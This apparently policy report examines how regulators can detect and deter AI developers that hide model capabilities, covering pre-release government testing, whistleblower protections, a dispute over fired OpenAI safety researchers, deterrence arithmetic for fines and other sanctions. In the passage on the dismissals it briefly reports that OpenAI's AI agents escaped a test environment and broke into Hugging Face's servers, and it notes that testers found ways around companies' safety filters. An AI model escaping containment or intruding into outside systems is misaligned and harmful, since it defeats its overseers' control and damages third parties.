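Government testers have less reason to worry about losing a client, but in the United States and Britain they also depend on companies' cooperation. The Next Web reports that in spring 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. The centre had fewer than 200 staff and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were never released. Companies often gave it versions without the usual safeguards, which makes it easier to measure what a model can do.

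The companies could withdraw from these agreements at any time. The centre could not demand a model, block its release or penalise a company that refused to take part. The executive order that followed in June also left testing voluntary.

In an early test of this kind in 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and its American counterpart examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The work covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards, and each institute ran its own tests. Charnock and colleagues describe later work in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around these filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

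Those results show that government experts can find problems the developer has missed. But the institutes examine the models that companies choose to provide, so a developer that wanted to hide a model could leave it unmentioned. The European Commission can legally demand information and access to models, but it would still need to know which model to ask about.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

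Employees can tell a regulator which model to ask about, and several laws protect them for doing so. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects their reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to investigate. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on their response.

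If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps employees, who rarely have access to the discussions that led to their dismissal.

SB 53 doesn't protect every engineer who uses a hidden model. A broader California law protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected breach of a law or regulation. It would cover a report that a company had concealed a capability from officials only if some law required the company to disclose it, which is one more reason to write that duty into law. A 2016 federal law also gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report a suspected legal violation. In the EU, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

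None of these laws clearly protects an employee who gives confidential information to an outside evaluator such as METR, which is not a government body.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed why this gap matters. News broke on 1 October that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company reportedly accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

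The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that they addressed it to OpenAI's safety committees and Mission Advisory Council. They feared that the way the company had talked about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in July. In that incident, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said "talking to METR" was his job and that he had received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments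 to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

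It is hard to tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. If OpenAI is right, they breached confidentiality, which many employers would punish. But even a justified dismissal could make other employees more cautious with assessors if they do not know what they are allowed to discuss. Companies that invite assessors should therefore give staff written rules on what they may share. A disclosure law could also protect employees who answer an assessor's questions, as long as the assessor keeps the information confidential.

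### Following one false declaration

Suppose a regulator is considering a rule for models that break into practice networks in at least half of their attempts. A developer sells model A, which succeeds in 20% of attempts. The developer's staff also use an undisclosed model, B, which the company made by training A further. In March an internal test shows that B succeeds in 60% of attempts. In April the chief executive and the head of testing sign a declaration that lists only A and gives 20% as the highest result.

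| Check | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Records of computing power used in training | B's extra training took 7 million of the 400 million chip-hours the company used that year | Probably missed |
| Records of models in internal use | B does 40% of the work that staff give to AI models | Caught, unless the company falsifies the records |
| Government test of the declared model | A succeeds in 22% of attempts | Missed |
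| Embedded assessor | B is on the list of models available to staff | Caught only if the assessor can tell the regulator |
| Internal documents | A log of the March test, sent to the head of testing | Proves knowledge, if officials can demand it |
| Employee | An engineer who uses B every day | Caught only if the engineer knows about the declaration and reports it |

The government test could do harm here, because its 22% result would seem to confirm that the developer was honest. The computing records would have worked better if the company had trained B from scratch. That training would have taken 2 × 10^26 operations, or about 139 million chip-hours, more than a third of the year's total.

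Because the declaration is confidential, the assessor and the engineer don't know that the company left out B, and they might assume that officials already know about it. The regulator could solve this without revealing anything to competitors by requiring the developer to show the list of declared models to its assessors and to staff who work on training and testing. Any of them could then notice that B was missing.

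Once officials know that B exists, they can demand access and test it. A score of 60% would show what the model can do, but the company could say it had never seen such a result. The March log would disprove that claim and show that the head of testing knew. Officials would need other evidence, such as a message or a colleague's account of a meeting, to establish whether the chief executive knew.

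Now suppose that the company had never tested B, although engineers had seen it break into a practice network. The declaration would still be false because it left out B, and the sample clause would also have required the company to report what the engineers saw. But there would be no log, so to prove that the company knew of the capability, officials would have to rely on what the engineers were willing to tell them.

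## Penalties large enough to deter concealment

When officials prove that a developer hid a model, the size of the penalty affects whether other developers will take the same risk. A developer deciding whether to hide a capability knows that officials may never find out, so a penalty equal to what it would gain by lying is too small to stop it.

### The deterrence condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from any other use of their time and money. Applied to a developer that cares only about its average profit, this gives a simple condition for deterrence:

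*chance of detection × penalty > gain from concealment*

Detection has to include proving the case and collecting the money, since a company loses nothing if officials merely suspect it.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover hides a capability, and the regulator adopts a laxer rule as a result. The rule saves the developer $100 million a year for five years, or $500 million in total. Officials have a one-in-four chance of discovering the concealment. A $1 billion fine would therefore cost the developer $250 million on average, leaving it $250 million better off for hiding the capability. To make concealment unprofitable, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion, or 4% of the developer's annual turnover.

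Nobody knows the real chance of detection, because undiscovered cases leave no record. It could be much lower than one in four for a model that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper found that neither California's law nor New York's provides for independent verification of what developers report. If the chance were one in 20, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion, a fifth of the developer's turnover.

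In this formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts commonly believe the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment, and that none of the prominent theories of crime explained why. If that belief is correct, a regulator with money to spend should put it into inspections before asking for larger fines.

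### What current laws can impose

The table applies the highest fines in four laws and one bill to the developer in the example.

| Law or bill | Highest fine | Average cost at a one-in-four chance | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $250,000 | Too small even if detection is certain |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $250,000, then $750,000 | Too small even if detection is certain |
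| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | $1 million a day, or $365 million for a year | $91 million | Too small even if detection is certain |
| EU merger law | 1% of turnover, or $500 million | $125 million | Certain detection would only cancel the gain |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion | $375 million | More than one in three |

The California fine applies to large frontier developers that make a false statement about catastrophic risk, fail to file a required document, fail to report an incident or break their own safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect the fine. Smaller frontier developers must also avoid false statements, but they do not face this fine. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same four kinds of violation and does not let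 members of the public sue.

A developer could commit several violations in one scheme. If it sent officials a false summary every three months for three years, 12 in all, California could fine it up to $12 million and New York up to $34 million. To fine it $2 billion, California would need to prove 2,000 violations and New York nearly 670.

California's lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly. New York also lowered its limits, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even the original limits would have been far too small for this example. Fines of this size may still encourage a company to file paperwork on time, and a public lawsuit would hurt its reputation, but they cannot offset a large financial gain from misleading a regulator.

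The FRONTIER Act's daily fines could add up to much more. The July text from the US House of Representatives, since revised, counts each day that a violation continues as a separate violation. Over the five years in the example, the fines could reach about $1.8 billion, slightly less than the $2 billion needed. But the bill bans false statements only in the public reports that accompany a model's release, and only if the developer knows the statements are false. A court might also treat a false statement as a single violation rather than one that continues each day.

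The EU AI Act comes closest to deterring the developer. The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose this fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information, or for failure to answer or provide access to a model, even if the provider was only careless. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* sets a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading national authorities or the bodies that certify AI systems.

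The 3% limit might not apply to a developer that misled officials in a voluntary consultation about a new rule, because the Commission would not have made a formal request. Officials could close this gap by sending their questions as formal requests, if they have the power to do so for a future rule.

The 1% limit in merger law does not apply to AI rulemaking, but merger law shows how the timing of an offence can limit a fine. In the General Electric case, the European Commission held that the company committed the offence when it filed the incorrect form, so the fine did not depend on how long the error went uncorrected. Officials also had only three years to pursue the offence, though each step in their investigation restarted that period. A developer could keep an internal model secret for longer than three years. An AI law could treat each day without a required correction as a further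 offence and start the time limit when officials discover the concealment.

### Why larger fines are not enough

Economic theory offers an argument for very large fines. Inspecting companies costs a government more than fining them, so it could save money by inspecting fewer companies and imposing larger fines on those it catches. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) start from a simple version of this argument, which they credit to Becker. In their model, the best fine takes everything the offender has, because the government could raise any smaller fine and cut inspections without weakening deterrence.

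That conclusion depends on inspections always reaching the right answer and fines costing society nothing. It works poorly for AI developers, for several reasons.

Some companies could not pay a fine large enough to deter concealment. Suppose a developer with $600 million in annual revenue gains $200 million by hiding a capability. If the chance of detection is one in four, the fine would have to exceed $800 million, more than its annual revenue. If such a fine would bankrupt the company, a larger one would not add any deterrence, because the owners cannot lose more than the company is worth.

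Officials and courts may also impose less than the maximum. Fines under the AI Act must be proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel them. GE's fine was about a twentieth of the legal maximum, and the European Commission took into account its arguments about the value of the merger and the size of the business involved. At the same fraction of the AI Act's limit, the developer in the example would pay about $75 million, or $19 million on average. The Commission found GE only negligent, so a deliberate lie would probably bring a larger fine, but a company estimating its risk will look at the fines officials have imposed.

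Honest companies can make mistakes, particularly when reporting AI capabilities, which are hard to measure. Suppose a careful developer has a 3% chance in each rulemaking of overlooking a result and being punished for it. A $2 billion fine would then cost it an average of $60 million per rulemaking. It could reduce this risk by reporting every minor finding, which would make the important ones harder to find, or by running fewer tests.

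A law could set a lower limit on fines for careless errors than for deliberate lies, but liars would then claim that they were careless. Suppose officials catch a lying developer a quarter of the time and can prove intent in half of those cases. If the limit for carelessness were $125 million, the fine for a deliberate lie would have to exceed $3.875 billion to keep the average fine across all lies, including those never caught, above $500 million. Good records of who saw each test result would make intent easier to prove and so reduce the fine needed.

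Better detection avoids most of these difficulties. If embedded assessors, computing records and protected employees raised the chance of detection to 50%, a fine of just over $1 billion would be enough, well within the AI Act's limit. The law could also make a developer repay what it gained. In the original example, a 3% fine plus repayment of $500 million would total $2 billion, the point at which lying stops being profitable. But officials would have to estimate the gain, and the developer would dispute their figure.

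### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

A developer that has already lied may want to correct the record but fear the fine. Kaplow and Shavell analysed how much less a government should charge people who report their own offences. In their model, someone who stays silent faces a chance *p* of an inspection and pays a fine *s* if the inspection reveals the offence. Someone who confesses pays a smaller amount, *r*, for certain. An offender who cares only about the average cost will confess if:

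*r ≤ p × s*

Setting the penalty for confessing (*r*) equal to the probability of being caught (*p*) times the penalty if caught (*s*) leaves the incentive to obey the law unchanged, because an offender expects to pay the same amount whether or not they confess. The government saves money because it does not have to investigate people who confess. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit, since they pay a known amount instead of risking a much larger one.

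Kaplow and Shavell show that confessions can make enforcement worthwhile even when inspections are very expensive. If nobody confesses, the government has to inspect guilty and innocent people alike, and the cost may exceed the benefit. Confessions reduce that cost because the government only has to inspect people who say they have done nothing wrong. The saving would probably be smaller for AI, because there are few frontier developers and a regulator would still have to check that each confession was complete.

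The reduced fine for confessing also needs a lower limit. Suppose the fine for hiding a capability is $2.4 billion and the chance of detection is one in four, so a developer that stays silent pays $600 million on average. If confessing after five years reduced the fine to $100 million, the developer could hide the capability, save $500 million under the laxer rule, and then confess and keep $400 million. To prevent this, the reduced fine must be larger than the developer's gain.

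The right discount therefore depends on when the developer confesses:

1. **Before the regulator adopts the rule.** The developer has gained nothing yet and officials can still change the text, so the law could waive the fine entirely.
2. **One year after adoption.** The developer has saved $100 million and will save another $150 million if officials take 18 months to amend the rule. A fine of $300 million would exceed this $250 million gain. Confessing would also cost the developer the remaining $250 million of expected savings, for a total of $550 million. Since silence would cost $600 million on average, confessing would still be the better choice.
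3. **After officials have found evidence.** The developer is no longer telling them anything new, so it should get little or no discount.

The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a similar system. Under its audit policy, revised in 2000, a company can avoid the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of an offence if it finds the problem through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and meets several other conditions. If it finds the problem another way but meets the remaining conditions, that part of the fine falls by 75%. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the law, so companies can't profit by confessing late.

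The EPA's earlier amnesty for unreported studies of toxic substances suggests that companies respond to lower penalties, though the prospect of an amnesty may have made some of them less careful about reporting beforehand. An AI regulator that offered one amnesty could expect developers to wait for another.

GE's case shows why a discount needs a deadline. The European Commission offered GE a smaller fine in return for accepting the accusations, but GE declined. GE later argued that it deserved a reduction because it had admitted its errors, apologised and quickly filed a corrected form. The Commission refused, partly because GE had corrected the form only after officials learned the truth from a customer.

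American law also punishes some failures to report separately from the underlying harm. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a company that releases a hazardous substance. It can face fines or imprisonment for not reporting the release, as well as any penalty for the release itself. An AI law could similarly make it an offence to fail to report a dangerous capability without making it an offence to have one.

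### Comparing other sanctions

Courts can deter people from hiding patents by refusing to enforce them, but a developer with a hidden capability has no equivalent right to lose. Regulators would therefore need other sanctions alongside fines.

| Sanction | Whom it hits | What officials must prove | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal liability | The executive who signed the declaration | The executive knew it was false or did not make reasonable checks | People may refuse to sign or avoid learning about results |
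| Reopening the rule | Every developer that the rule covers | The hidden capability matters to the rule | It is slow, and honest competitors also face stricter duties |
| Delaying deployment | The company and its customers | The declaration was false and concerned the delayed model | Internal use can continue unless the law covers it |
| Exclusion from consultation | The company's representatives | The company misled officials | The regulator loses a source of information |
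| Criminal prosecution | The company, its employees or both | Someone deliberately lied, beyond reasonable doubt | Cases are slow and difficult to win |

**Personal liability.** Shareholders pay a company's fine, while the executives who decided to lie may have collected their bonuses and left. In the GE case, a lawyer signed the incorrect form on the company's behalf, but the Commission fined only the company. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify the company's financial reports. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

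The deterrence condition applies to individuals too. If concealment raised the value of an executive's shares by $10 million and the chance of detection were one in four, a fine would have to exceed $40 million, unless the executive also feared prison or the loss of a career. A ban on running an AI company could deter an executive more than a fine, particularly if the company would reimburse the fine.

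An executive who is liable only for deliberate lies has a reason not to ask what the tests found. The law could remove that reason by requiring anyone who signs a declaration to make reasonable checks, such as asking the head of each testing team for a written list of results. It should not make signers liable for every error, because few people would then agree to run a testing department. Officials would also need to investigate people senior to those who wrote the declaration. After the 737 MAX crashes, prosecutors charged Boeing's former chief technical pilot, whom a jury acquitted, but nobody senior to him faced trial.

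**Reopening the rule** is the only sanction in the table that fixes the rule itself. Officials can amend a rule whenever new evidence justifies it, without proving that anyone lied. But reopening does little to deter concealment. Suppose officials catch the developer after two years and need another 18 months to change the rule. The developer then keeps $350 million of the $500 million it expected to save. Since officials catch it only a quarter of the time, its average gain falls from $500 million to about $463 million. The fine needed to deter it therefore falls from $2 billion to $1.85 billion.

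Delaying deployment can cost a large developer more than most fines. If a new model would earn $500 million in profit each month, keeping it off the market for four months would cost $2 billion, and some customers might move to competitors permanently. But the cost depends on when officials discover the concealment, so a developer with no launch planned would lose almost nothing, while one about to release its main product might lose far more than the offence deserved.

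The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, but only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the US House of Representatives text, the secretary could limit an order to particular users or purposes and would have to explain the evidence in writing. The order would normally also cover modified versions of the model, so a developer could not avoid it by training the model a little further. Congress could extend these provisions to false declarations and have each order last until officials received the missing information.

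**Exclusion from consultation.** A regulator could stop inviting a dishonest company to private meetings and advisory groups. This is quick and easy, but the company could still submit written comments or speak through a trade association. If only a few companies have frontier models, excluding one would also make officials more dependent on its competitors for information. Officials would do better to keep questioning the company and require evidence for each answer.

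**Criminal prosecution.** Deliberately lying to a US federal agency about something important is already a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison in most cases. Prosecutors would not need to show that the lie changed the rule. Staying silent is generally a crime only if the person had a legal duty to speak, and a law requiring developers to disclose capabilities would create that duty.

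States could add their own offences. According to its text on LegiPlex, an earlier California AI bill would have expanded the crime of perjury, which usually means lying under oath or in a statement signed under penalty of perjury. SB 53 relies on civil fines instead.

Criminal fines on companies can still be too small. In the Boeing case, prosecutors thought they could demand at most twice what the company had saved. For the developer in the example, that would be $1 billion, and a one-in-four chance of conviction would reduce the expected fine to $250 million. A limit of twice the gain deters a company only if it thinks conviction is more likely than not, which would be hard to achieve when prosecutors must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. A company cannot take on an executive's prison sentence, so prosecutors should reserve criminal charges mainly for individuals who knowingly signed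 a false declaration.
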